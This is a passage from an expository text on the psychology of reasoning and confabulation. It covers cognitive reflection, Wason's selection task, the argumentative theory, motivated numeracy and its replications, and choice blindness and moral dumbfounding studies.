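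In another commentary on the same paper, David Melnikoff and John Bargh would drop the two systems. They favor a model in which people learn from experience which situations reward extra effort. A student who has often lost marks on trick questions might then slow down on anything that looks like one, even if no second answer comes to mind.

### Checks that fail

Almost anyone can do the arithmetic that rules out 10 cents, so Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick devoted much of their 59-study paper to why people still make the error. A person may have no doubts and never check the answer, may doubt it but find no better one, or may check it too leniently to notice the error. Meyer and Frederick gave people progressively more help, and the results show roughly how much each reason matters.

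*New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), a post on an economics blog, reports that 13 percent of people solved the problem without help and 23 percent did so with the mildest help, the warning "Be careful! Many people miss this problem". Readers learn from such a warning only that errors are common, and they can assume that it applies to others. In eight further experiments with 7,766 people, Meyer and Frederick therefore told people outright that 10 cents was not the answer. In five experiments, some people saw this hint next to the answer blank from the start, and they did 17 to 23 percentage points better than people without it. In the other three, people got the hint after answering and could change their answer, which raised accuracy by 16 to 22 points.

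Meyer and Frederick call people "careless" if they answer 10 cents but correct themselves after the hint. These people only needed a reason to doubt their answer. They call those who still don't reach 5 cents "hopeless", meaning that they can't or won't work out the answer. This group includes people who accept that 10 cents is wrong but don't know how to correct it, like those who guessed a smaller amount in the second-guess studies. It also includes many who don't accept that 10 cents is wrong. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, nearly half of the online participants stuck to 10 cents even after the hint.

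Another version priced the bat and ball at $110 together, with the bat costing $100 more than the ball, and asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5, which is correct. Of the 2,002 people who took part, 31 percent answered correctly, more than twice as many as without the suggestion. They only had to check that $105 and $5 add up to $110 and differ by $100. But people weren't told that $10 was wrong, so those who felt sure of it could ignore the suggestion without doing any arithmetic.

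The most extreme version stated that the answer was $5 and asked people to enter the number 5. Of 1,001 people, 77 percent did so. The other 23 percent can't have failed for lack of mathematical skill, because the task no longer required any. Some had probably stopped reading once they recognized the puzzle, and others may have distrusted the instruction. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023), another economics blog post, suggests that some may have been joking, but doubts that this explains the result. It says a version that paid for right answers would have been useful. If the same share of people ignored the suggestion to consider $5, they would account for a third of the 69 percent who got that version wrong. The rest presumably read the suggestion but rejected it or failed to test it.

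Meyer and Frederick think that many people do check their answer but accept a near miss. The intuitive answer of 10 cents makes the bat cost 90 cents more than the ball, which is close enough to the required dollar to pass a rough check. The same check would catch a larger error. If the bat and ball still cost $1.10 together but the bat costs only 60 cents more, subtraction suggests 50 cents for the ball. That leaves 60 cents for the bat, a difference of 10 cents instead of the required 60. As Meyer and Frederick reduced the price difference, people slowed down and the share of right answers rose from 14 to 57 percent.

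A smaller price difference may also make the lure less tempting. According to *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity*, 10 cents may appeal to people because $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and ten cents. Few people would split it as easily into 60 and 50 cents. The experiment supports the idea of a rough check, but people may also have done better because they had a weaker intuition to correct.

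People may also be lenient because they believe they have already worked out the answer. *Precise/not precise (PNP)* treats 10 cents as the result of a wrong calculation done mindlessly, arguing that a vague hunch would not lead most people to exactly the same figure. One of Meyer and Frederick's experiments also suggested that most people get 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. Rechecking that subtraction will show that it is correct, but can't reveal that it was the wrong calculation for this problem.

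### When deliberating makes judgment worse

Thinking about a judgment can fail to correct an error, and it can also make a good judgment worse. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked for a consumer magazine. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while others wrote about an unrelated topic. The ratings of students who wrote about the unrelated topic had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who analyzed their reasons. Wilson and Schooler propose that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then adjust their preferences to fit those reasons. The result counts as worse judgment only if the experts' ranking is a good standard for what students should like.

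Describing something in words can also impair memory of it, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery and later asked them to pick the robber from a set of photographs. In one experiment, 38 percent of those who had spent five minutes describing the robber's face chose correctly, compared with 64 percent of those who had done an unrelated task.

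In a large replication organized by Alogna and colleagues (2014), the size of the effect depended on timing. In 31 laboratories, people who described the robber right after the video and saw the photographs about 20 minutes later did only 4 percentage points worse than people who had described nothing. In 22 laboratories, people waited 20 minutes before writing the description and saw the photographs soon afterwards, and the difference was 16 points. The robber was always among the photographs, but people could say that he wasn't. Describing him may have made some people more reluctant to choose anyone, even if they remembered his face just as well.

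Putting thoughts into words does not harm every kind of thinking. Ball and Richardson report that people who thought aloud while solving the verbal reflection test did no worse than people who worked in silence. The reasoning that shows one must light the match first is easy to put into words, unlike the taste of jam or the look of a face.

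## Reasoning used to justify a conclusion already reached

The jam tasters in Wilson and Schooler's experiment seem to have adjusted their preferences to fit the reasons they could think of. People also find reasons to fit a choice they have already made. Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans found a clear case of this in 1975 while studying a card puzzle, and it led them to an early dual-process theory.

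### The same cards, different reasons

In Wason's selection task, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the cards show A, D, 3 and 7. People are given the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other, and must say which cards they would turn over to find out whether the rule is true. Only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule, so the right cards are A and 7. Turning over the 3 is pointless because the rule allows any letter behind it. Most people choose the A alone, or the A and the 3.

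Wason and Evans also gave people the rule "if A then not 3". Only an A paired with a 3 would break this rule, so A and 3 are the right cards. Lucas (2007) recounts in *Relevance and Rationalisation in the Wason Selection Task* that people picked the A and the 3 under both rules, which was right for this rule but wrong for the first. They explained their choice as trying to prove the first rule true, but as trying to disprove the second.

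Looking for a card that would disprove the rule is the correct method, and anyone who had really used it would have turned over the 7 under the first rule. Wason and Evans concluded that people unconsciously choose the cards that the rule mentions and that their explanations are rationalizations. Evans later suggested that the word "not" makes so little difference to the choice because a rule against having a 3 still draws attention to the 3, just as "I did not go shopping" is still a sentence about shopping.

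Another possible reading is that the negative rule helped people see what a counterexample would look like, because it names the number that would break it. In that case, their reason for turning over the 3 was accurate, even though they failed to apply the same idea to the other rule.

In a follow-up experiment, Evans and Wason (1976) gave separate groups different solutions to a reasoning problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked people to justify it. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they were given, and were generally very confident in those reasons. Evidently, people can justify a wrong answer on request and believe their justification. However, the experimenters had told them the solution was correct, so they had less reason to doubt it than they would an answer of their own.

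Evans also tried to observe rationalization as it happened. If people think about a card mainly to justify choosing it, they should spend longer on the cards they choose than on those they reject. Evans found this difference when people used a mouse pointer to indicate the card they were considering, but Roberts argued that the pointing itself could have caused it. Lucas tracked people's eye movements instead and still found the difference, although it was always small. When Lucas asked people to think aloud, they also said more about both sides of the cards they chose. These results fit rationalization, but people would also spend longer on a card if thinking about it led them to choose it. In *Do people reason on the Wason selection task?* (2010), Evans and Ball still doubted that card choices reflect reasoning.

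### The argumentative theory

Dual-process theorists usually regard this kind of justification as a failure of deliberation. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think psychologists have misunderstood its function. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they point out that researchers had studied in detail how people reason but had hardly asked what reasoning is for. They think it evolved so that people could produce arguments to persuade others and judge the arguments others make. Mercier (2016) describes this argumentative theory as the main challenger to the standard view of reasoning.

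The theory starts from the problem that people learn a great deal from one another, but speakers may be mistaken or dishonest. Pecher (2026), whose master's thesis *Social Reasoning in Machines* tests the theory on debates between AI models, explains that this problem arises when people's interests partly conflict. If their interests matched perfectly, listeners could believe what they heard, and if their interests were completely opposed, they would ignore each other. In between, listeners need a way to filter out false or harmful information.

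Mercier and Sperber hold that reasoning evolved because speakers benefit from producing arguments and listeners benefit from evaluating them. A listener who won't take a speaker's word can still check whether a conclusion follows from things the listener already accepts. Speakers can therefore convince people who don't fully trust them, and listeners can accept useful information without having to trust its source. Mercier and Sperber use this account to predict how people reason today.

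One prediction is that people will be biased toward their own side when they produce arguments. They need arguments for that side to persuade others, and finding arguments for the other side would be wasted effort. In a discussion, this bias can divide the work efficiently, since each person argues one side and leaves the other to someone else.

We should also expect people to be lazy when they produce arguments and settle for weak ones. Finding the argument most likely to convince a particular listener is hard, and a listener who isn't convinced will usually say why. It takes less effort to start with a rough argument and improve it in response to objections.

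By contrast, the theory predicts that people are demanding when they evaluate arguments as listeners, and that they reject bad arguments more often than good ones. Listeners would be easy to mislead if they accepted every argument, but would learn nothing if they rejected them all.

If all this is right, people reason poorly alone because they produce biased, weak arguments that nobody challenges. Mercier and Sperber expect reasoning to work much better in discussion, so experiments on groups are an important test of their theory.

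### Rejecting one's own argument

It is hard to compare how people produce arguments with how they judge other people's, because the arguments differ in quality. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) solved this problem by getting people to judge their own arguments without realizing the arguments were theirs. They adapted a technique called choice blindness, in which experimenters secretly switch a person's answer.

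In the first experiment, 237 people in the United States solved five short logic problems online, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. The experimenters then showed them each problem again, reminded them of their answer, and gave them an answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant. People could then change their own answers.

For one of the five problems, the reminder misstated people's own answers, and the "other participant's" answer and argument were the ones they had written themselves a few minutes earlier. The false reminder showed the right answer to people who had originally been wrong, and the most common wrong answer to people who had been right.

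When the experimenters described the trick afterwards, 53 percent of people said they had noticed it. Only 32 percent of those could say which problem it involved, so the true figure may be lower, but to be safe Trouche and colleagues excluded everyone who said they had noticed from the main analysis. They also excluded three people who had switched to some other wrong answer. Of the remaining 108 people, 60 (56 percent) rejected their own argument. People were more likely to reject it if it supported a wrong answer (66 percent) than a right one (41 percent).

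The share of right answers rose from 41 to 62 percent. Forty-two people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, while 18 did the reverse.

A second experiment, with 174 people, tested how critical people were while writing their arguments. Participants first gave a fast, intuitive answer to each problem, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer while writing. They abandoned 17 percent of their wrong answers and 13 percent of their right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experimenters then repeated the trick, which 46 percent of participants said they noticed. The rest rejected 69 percent of their own arguments for wrong answers and 43 percent of their arguments for right ones.

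Among the people who did not notice the switch, 53 percent had first answered the switched problem correctly. After writing an argument, 43 percent were correct, and after judging that argument as someone else's, 64 percent were. Writing the argument gave them a second look at the problem, but their answers improved only when the argument was presented as someone else's and a different answer appeared under their own name.

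These figures exclude the participants who noticed the trick, about half of the total, and the exclusion was not random. In the first experiment, 64 percent of those who had answered correctly noticed the trick, compared with 41 percent of those who had answered incorrectly. An article in Discover therefore suggests that some of the remaining participants were not paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. Inattention could explain why they missed the trick, and perhaps why many kept the answer presented as their own, but it doesn't easily explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

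Participants may have responded differently to good and bad arguments for another reason. Everyone who had been wrong now saw the right answer presented as their own. Some may have recognized that it was right without examining the argument against it. If so, the experiment measured both how well people judge arguments and how well they choose between two answers.

Trouche and colleagues think people are easy on their own arguments because they always start out agreeing with the conclusions, not because the arguments are their own. In earlier research that the paper reviews, people who agreed with a conclusion were also uncritical of other people's arguments for it, and were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. If they are right, showing an argument to someone else will help only if that person is inclined to doubt the conclusion.

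### Objections to the evolutionary claim

A person can accept these findings without accepting that reasoning evolved for argument. Evans raised this objection in a 2011 commentary, *Reasoning Is for Thinking, Not Just for Arguing*. Evans argues that deliberation lets people imagine the consequences of actions they have not yet taken. That ability would be useful even to someone with nobody to argue with.

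Mercier and Sperber accept that people can reason usefully on their own. But they argue that a mechanism should suit its function, and that a bias toward one's existing opinion helps in persuading others but hurts private planning. Someone who looks only for reasons why a route is safe will sometimes walk into danger. This argument is only as strong as the evidence that solitary reasoning is biased and uncritical, and in the two-response experiments a second look improved accuracy somewhat on every task.

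Limited working memory may also explain lazy reasoning, without assuming that reasoning evolved for argument. According to the theory of mental models, which Lucas describes, people picture as few possibilities as they can to save effort. Someone who pictures only one possibility will miss the counterexamples to their own conclusion. This explanation is simpler, but it doesn't by itself explain the second half of Trouche and colleagues' result, in which people rejected the same arguments once they disagreed with them. Perhaps disagreement prompts people to picture a second possibility.

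Another possibility is that people learn at school or at work to defend their own views and attack other people's. Trouche and colleagues recruited only adults in the United States, so their experiments can't separate an evolved tendency from a learned one. Studies of young children and of other cultures are better suited to that question, and Mercier has worked on both.

Other critics doubt that listeners judge arguments on their merits, since people often seem to care more about who is speaking. Mercier and Sperber (2019) reply that a speaker's status should affect how much effort people put into understanding an argument, but not their verdict once they have made that effort, just as a sound mathematical proof convinces competent mathematicians even if a scoundrel presents it. Mercier and colleagues tested this by giving people equally strong arguments from sources they either trusted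 or distrusted a great deal, and the source did not seem to affect how people rated the arguments. But Mercier and Sperber concede a lot to the critics by accepting that status affects effort. Outside an experiment, people can stop listening to someone they distrust, and then a good argument cannot persuade them.

### Does deliberation make people more partisan?

If people use deliberation mainly to defend what they already believe, those who are best at it should also be best at defending their side in politics. The law professor Dan Kahan has made this stronger claim and tested it with an experiment on how people interpret data.

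Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, compare two explanations of why the public remains divided over factual questions such as whether gun control reduces crime. One is that many people can't understand the evidence. The other, identity-protective cognition, is that people interpret evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their group. One voter's opinion about gun control has practically no effect on crime, but a voter can lose friends and trust by holding an opinion the group rejects. Kahan and colleagues therefore consider it rational for an individual to reason this way, even though it is harmful when everyone does.

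They asked 1,111 American adults to interpret the results of a fictional study, using a table of four numbers. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of such a table, about cities that did or didn't introduce gun control:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with a decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 25% |
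| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 16% |

The last column, which participants would have to calculate, shows that crime fell in a larger share of the cities with gun control. But 223 is the largest number in the table, and people who compare it with the 75 beside it or the 107 below it will conclude that gun control increases crime. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

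Each person saw one of four versions. In two, the study was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and in the other two it was about a skin cream for rashes. Within each pair, the numbers were the same but the column headings were switched, which reversed the correct conclusion. The researchers also measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, using a test that included the three items of the Cognitive Reflection Test.

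Fifty-nine percent of people chose the wrong conclusion. In the skin-cream versions, people with higher numeracy were clearly more likely to be right, and their politics made no difference. About 75 percent of the top tenth for numeracy were right, compared with 48 percent of the top half. In the gun-control versions, only 57 percent of the top tenth were right.

Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how much politics mattered at two levels of numeracy. Among people with three right answers on the numeracy test, those whose political side the data supported were 25 percentage points more likely to interpret the table correctly than those whose side the data contradicted. Among people with seven right answers, the gap was 45 points.

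The gap widened because numerate people used their skill on only some of the tables. When the correct answer suited their politics, highly numerate conservatives were 21 percentage points more likely to find it than less numerate conservatives, and for liberals the difference was 32 points. When the correct answer was unwelcome, the differences were 3 and 11 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Kahan and colleagues infer that people stop thinking when a shortcut gives them the answer they want and look more closely when it doesn't, but that only the numerate can then work out what the table shows.

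The key estimate, the 20-point difference between the two gaps, has a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true difference could be as small as 4 points. The experiment also had few highly numerate people. The top tenth of the 1,111 participants, divided among four tables and two political sides, comes to about 14 people per group.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Later studies have mostly confirmed that people interpret such tables in favor of their own side, but have had much less success showing that numerate people do this more.

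*Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, by Ballarini and Sloman, reports an early failure to replicate the effect. They found partisan bias, but it was not greater among numerate people. In emails reproduced in the blog post *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that their study was not a true replication because it differed from the original in sample size and in how widely participants varied in numeracy and politics. That objection has less force against *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, which also did not reproduce the effect in a large study with a plan published in advance.

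*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reports what is probably the most thorough test so far, with a large, nationally representative sample of Americans and five contentious issues. People again interpreted the tables more accurately when the result suited their politics. But numerate people were more accurate whether or not it suited them, which contradicts the idea that they use their skill only to defend their own side.

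The effect of numeracy on bias may also vary by topic. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, gave about 1,200 Swedes tables on whether taking in refugees affects crime and whether gender quotas affect company profits. Numerate people were less biased on refugees and more biased on gender quotas.

All these studies compare people who differ in skill, and such people also differ in education, interest in politics and much else. Strömbäck and colleagues therefore also varied how long people could think. Half of the participants had to interpret each table within 45 seconds, and the rest had as long as they liked. Time pressure should have reduced partisan bias if deliberation produced it, and increased it if deliberation corrected it, but it did neither. However, people under time pressure typically took 32 seconds and the others 56, so both groups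 had time to deliberate.

### How prior beliefs can look like bias

Even when people clearly favor their own side's conclusion, they may be relying on their prior beliefs rather than protecting their identity. People on different sides believe different things before they see the evidence, and it is reasonable to interpret new evidence in light of what one already believes.

The standard rule for doing this is Bayes' rule. It says that a person's odds on a claim after seeing evidence should equal their earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

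new odds = earlier odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that the claim is that gun bans reduce crime, and that a study finds the opposite. If this finding is half as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1/2. Someone who started out 80 percent sure of the claim had odds of 4 to 1:

4 × 1/2 = 2, or 67 percent

Someone who was only 20 percent sure had odds of 1 to 4:

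1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, or 11 percent

Both people responded correctly to the same study and became less confident in the claim. They still disagree about as much as before, and an observer might accuse the first person of ignoring the evidence.

Prior beliefs about gun control could have affected people's answers even though Kahan and colleagues asked only what a table showed. Someone who can't work out the table has to guess, and a sensible guess is the result that seems most likely to be true. Prior beliefs could also explain why numerate people showed a larger gap. People have good reason to check a calculation that gives a surprising result, such as a grocery bill of $4,000. If everyone checks surprising results but only numerate people know how to find the mistake, that would produce the pattern Kahan and colleagues found, even if nobody cared what their friends thought.

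Researchers can test this explanation by measuring people's prior beliefs. Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for these beliefs and still found that people were more accurate when the result suited their politics. Something other than prior belief may therefore be involved, although survey questions measure beliefs imprecisely, so some of their influence could remain after the adjustment.

If people fall back on their beliefs when reading a table because the calculation is hard, they should do so less when they don't have to calculate. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, using tables about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms affects support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but putting the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. People determined to protect their side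 could have ignored the percentages too, so much of the original bias probably came from avoiding a difficult calculation.

### Lazy or biased?

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reached a similar conclusion in *Lazy, Not Biased* (2019), after asking 3,446 people to judge the accuracy of true and false political headlines. People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines favored their own side. If people used deliberation to defend their side, those who did well on the test should have been more likely to believe false headlines that suited their politics.

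That study also relied on differences between people, but Bence Bago, Rand and Pennycook then varied deliberation directly. In *Fake News, Fast and Slow* (2020), they had 1,635 people judge headlines in a two-response experiment. In their second responses, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. Deliberation made people more accurate but didn't change the political gap in what they believed.

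Pennycook and Rand use "lazy" for readers who don't stop to think, while Trouche and colleagues use it for people who do think but don't criticize what they come up with. The two findings are compatible because a headline is someone else's claim, and the argumentative theory predicts that people are fairly good at judging other people's claims.

Deliberation may also work better on headlines than on other material. Many false headlines are implausible, and a reader can reject them after a moment's thought about how the world works. Readers can't rely on plausibility in the same way when they interpret a table of crime figures or consider a moral or political question on which they already have many arguments. There is little evidence that deliberation generally makes people more partisan, but the evidence doesn't rule out that this happens on some topics.

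### Cushman's case for rationalization

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that rationalization can be useful to the person who does it, apart from any role in persuading others.

Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct or social norms rather than from weighing consequences. Someone who has acted in one of these ways may then work out which beliefs and desires would have made the action rational, and adopt them. This explanation of the action is false, because those beliefs and desires did not cause it. But habits often persist because they have worked, and norms often reflect other people's experience, so the adopted beliefs may well be true.

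Cushman argues that rationalization can turn information contained in a habit into a belief that the person can reason with. Suppose a cook always soaks a certain kind of bean overnight because everyone in the family does. When a guest asks why, the cook says that unsoaked beans would make people ill. The cook had never thought of this before, so it can't have been the reason for soaking them. But if it is true, the cook now knows something that the habit alone could not provide, such as what to look out for when buying canned beans or trying a recipe without soaking.

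The benefit of rationalization depends on where the behavior came from. A habit that generations of cooks have tested is likely to contain useful information, but the tendency to pick whichever cards a rule mentions contains very little. When Wason and Evans's participants justified choosing the 3 under the first rule, they gained only a false belief about how to test a rule. Even when a rationalization leaves a person with a true belief, it misleads anyone who wants to know why they acted, as the cook's correct claim about beans misled the guest about the cook's reasons.

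## How well people's explanations match the causes of their choices

The cook who soaks beans is an invented example, so we know the cook's stated reason is false. This is harder to show with real people, because nobody can directly observe what caused a person's choice. Researchers usually get around this by changing one detail of a situation, checking whether it affects what people choose, and then asking people to explain their choices.

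### Influences that people don't mention

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed earlier experiments on how well people's explanations match the causes of their choices and added several of their own. In the best known, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passersby judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

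The layout of the table clearly influenced people without their knowing it, but it is less clear how. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers look at goods from left to right and wait to choose until they have seen them all. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that a shopper might compare each pair with the one before and prefer the newer pair if it seems no worse. Position would then matter only because it determines which pair comes last. Such a shopper could truthfully deny having chosen by position, but would still be wrong to say the last pair was better made.

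In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. That pair hinted at Tide. Such pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they hinted at, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

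Many of those explanations may have been true. If 10 percent of people give the target answer without a hint and 20 percent give it with one, about half of those who give it after a hint would have given it anyway. The experiment shows that the students as a group left out a cause, but not which of them gave a false reason.

People can also reverse cause and effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Most students who saw the cold version found his looks, mannerisms and accent irritating, while most who saw the warm version found them attractive. Those who disliked the cold teacher said these traits had made them dislike him, although his coldness had evidently made the traits seem irritating.

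Other participants reported influences that had no measurable effect. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns, either with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86 percent of those who read the description said it had made the scene more moving.

In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier found that people can overlook what influenced them and credit something that did not. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart for anyone to hold both at once. One solution is to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when pressed. Maier gave some people a useless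 hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

### Memory or guesswork?

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, using theories they share with others in their culture, rather than by remembering how they made it. A stocking's weave, for example, is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table. On this view, people's explanations are often correct, but only because the plausible cause is often the real one. Outsiders who know the same theories should therefore be able to explain a person's choice as accurately as the person can.

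Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read an application for a job at a crisis center and rate the applicant on four qualities. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during the interview. The women then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who had not read the application estimated the effects from one-line descriptions of the details. The table gives the correlations.

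| Quality rated | Readers' reports compared with observers' estimates | Readers' reports compared with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other three qualities, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that an accurate report counts as evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

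The study is weaker than these numbers suggest. Each correlation compares averages for only five details, so a single detail can change it a great deal. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the statistical tests were unsuitable, and their reanalysis found evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. The question was also hard to answer. The effect of the spilled coffee is the difference between two groups of readers, one of which never read about it. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, point out that people can't answer such a question from memory, because they never made that comparison.

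Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports, because most of the details they expected to matter had no effect.

### Speaking for an action with an unknown cause

Some patients with severe epilepsy provide a clearer case. Surgeons treated them by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibers between the two halves of the brain. Each half receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and the left half usually controls speech. An experimenter can therefore show something to the right half without the information reaching the half that controls speech.

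Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described the most famous example in 1978. They briefly showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. Asked to choose related pictures from a set, P.S. pointed to a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The shovel went with the snow, which only the right half of the brain had seen. When they asked why, P.S. replied that the claw went with the chicken and that people need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left half of the brain, which makes sense of whatever the person does.

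This is a clear case of confabulation, because the researchers knew the real cause and knew that it had not reached the speaking half of the brain. P.S. could have said "I don't know" but gave a fluent answer. However, the evidence comes from a small number of patients with a history of epilepsy, and surgery had created the gap in their knowledge. These cases suggest what people may do when the cause of an action is hidden from them, but not how often this happens in people with intact brains.

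### Defending a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to get healthy people to give false explanations of their choices. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they then handed participants the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On three of the 15 trials they used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. The experimenter had hidden a second card, showing the other face, behind the one the participant could see (*Choice Blindness summary*, 2011).

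Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps when they happened, according to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). Including swaps that people later claimed to have noticed raised the figure to only about a quarter. Participants who noticed nothing explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that their original choice lacked. One person praised the woman's earrings, although the woman they had originally chosen wore none.

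BPS Research Digest reports that people explained the swapped faces with as much emotion, detail and confidence as the faces they had chosen. Listeners therefore can't identify the false explanations by how they sound. This doesn't show that the explanations of real choices were also false. In both cases people could look at a photograph and describe what was attractive about it, so the explanations might sound alike even if only some matched the original reasons.

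Johansson told the Digest that interviews afterwards ruled out another possibility, that some participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. Wu mentions newer measurements of people's pupils suggesting that some participants register a swap without reporting it. Detection also varies with the material. When the same laboratory secretly switched samples of jam and tea, people noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In studies of moral and political opinions, they noticed between a third and a half of the switches. People who compare answers written by AI models also miss most swaps.

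*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research. But the two methods test different things, because the people who chose stockings were explaining a choice they had made, while the choice blindness participants were explaining one they had not. Since these participants had accepted false information about what they chose, their explanations could not be accurate accounts of the original choice, however good their introspection was. Choice blindness shows that people can readily explain a choice they did not make.

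The false explanation can also have lasting effects. In follow-up studies Wu cites, people tended to prefer the swapped face when they chose again, and altered political answers shifted people's voting intentions. These results fit Cushman's idea that people adopt preferences that would make sense of what they seem to have done.

### Moral judgments without reasons

People may also keep a judgment after they run out of reasons for it. In 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described interviews with 30 students about offensive acts that seemed to harm nobody. In one story, Julie and her brother Mark have sex once while traveling. They use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer answered each objection with a detail from the story. For example, if a student mentioned birth defects, the interviewer mentioned the contraception.

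Only about 20 percent of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was acceptable. Many of the others gave up one reason after another but still said it was wrong, sometimes admitting that they couldn't explain why. Haidt and colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, and Haidt used it to argue that moral judgments usually come from intuition and that people find reasons for them afterwards.

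A student who admits to having no reason is not confabulating. But students first offered reasons such as birth defects, and kept their judgment when those reasons no longer applied. The judgment evidently didn't depend on those reasons, though it may have depended on others.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman made this objection in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They found that many people did not believe the siblings would come to no harm, even though the story said so. Someone who thinks that sex between siblings is likely to damage a family has a good reason to condemn it, and an interviewer's refusal to accept that reason doesn't make the person stop believing it. Others held the moral principle that incest is wrong even if it harms nobody. When Royzman and colleagues excluded people who had either kind of reason, hardly anyone still counted as dumbfounded.

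Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied that people who agree with a principle suggested by a researcher often don't mention it when explaining their judgment, and don't apply it consistently elsewhere. If so, they may have accepted the principle only because it fitted a judgment they had already made. Both sides agree that most people can recognize a reason for condemning Julie and Mark, but they disagree about whether that reason produced the judgment. Listing the reasons people endorse can't settle this.

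### How often are ordinary explanations false?

Experiments with hidden causes are bound to produce many false explanations, because the researchers have arranged for the real cause to be hard to see. The rate in ordinary life also depends on how often real causes are hidden. Let h be the share of choices with a hidden cause, a the rate of false explanations for those choices, and b the rate for all other choices:

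overall rate = h × a + (1 − h) × b

As an invented example, suppose people wrongly explain 90 percent of their choices when the cause is hidden from them and 10 percent when it isn't. If 5 percent of their choices have hidden causes, they wrongly explain 14 percent of all their choices (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1). If half do, they wrongly explain 50 percent. The experiments on stockings and faces provide evidence about how often people are wrong when the cause is hidden, but not about how often causes are hidden.

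Researchers can study choices that are more like ordinary ones by letting people decide as they like and then working out what they gave weight to. Morris, Carlson and colleagues did this with three samples of about 240 Americans in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). In two of the samples, each person made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. In the third sample, people chose between real movies and had to watch the trailer for one of their picks.

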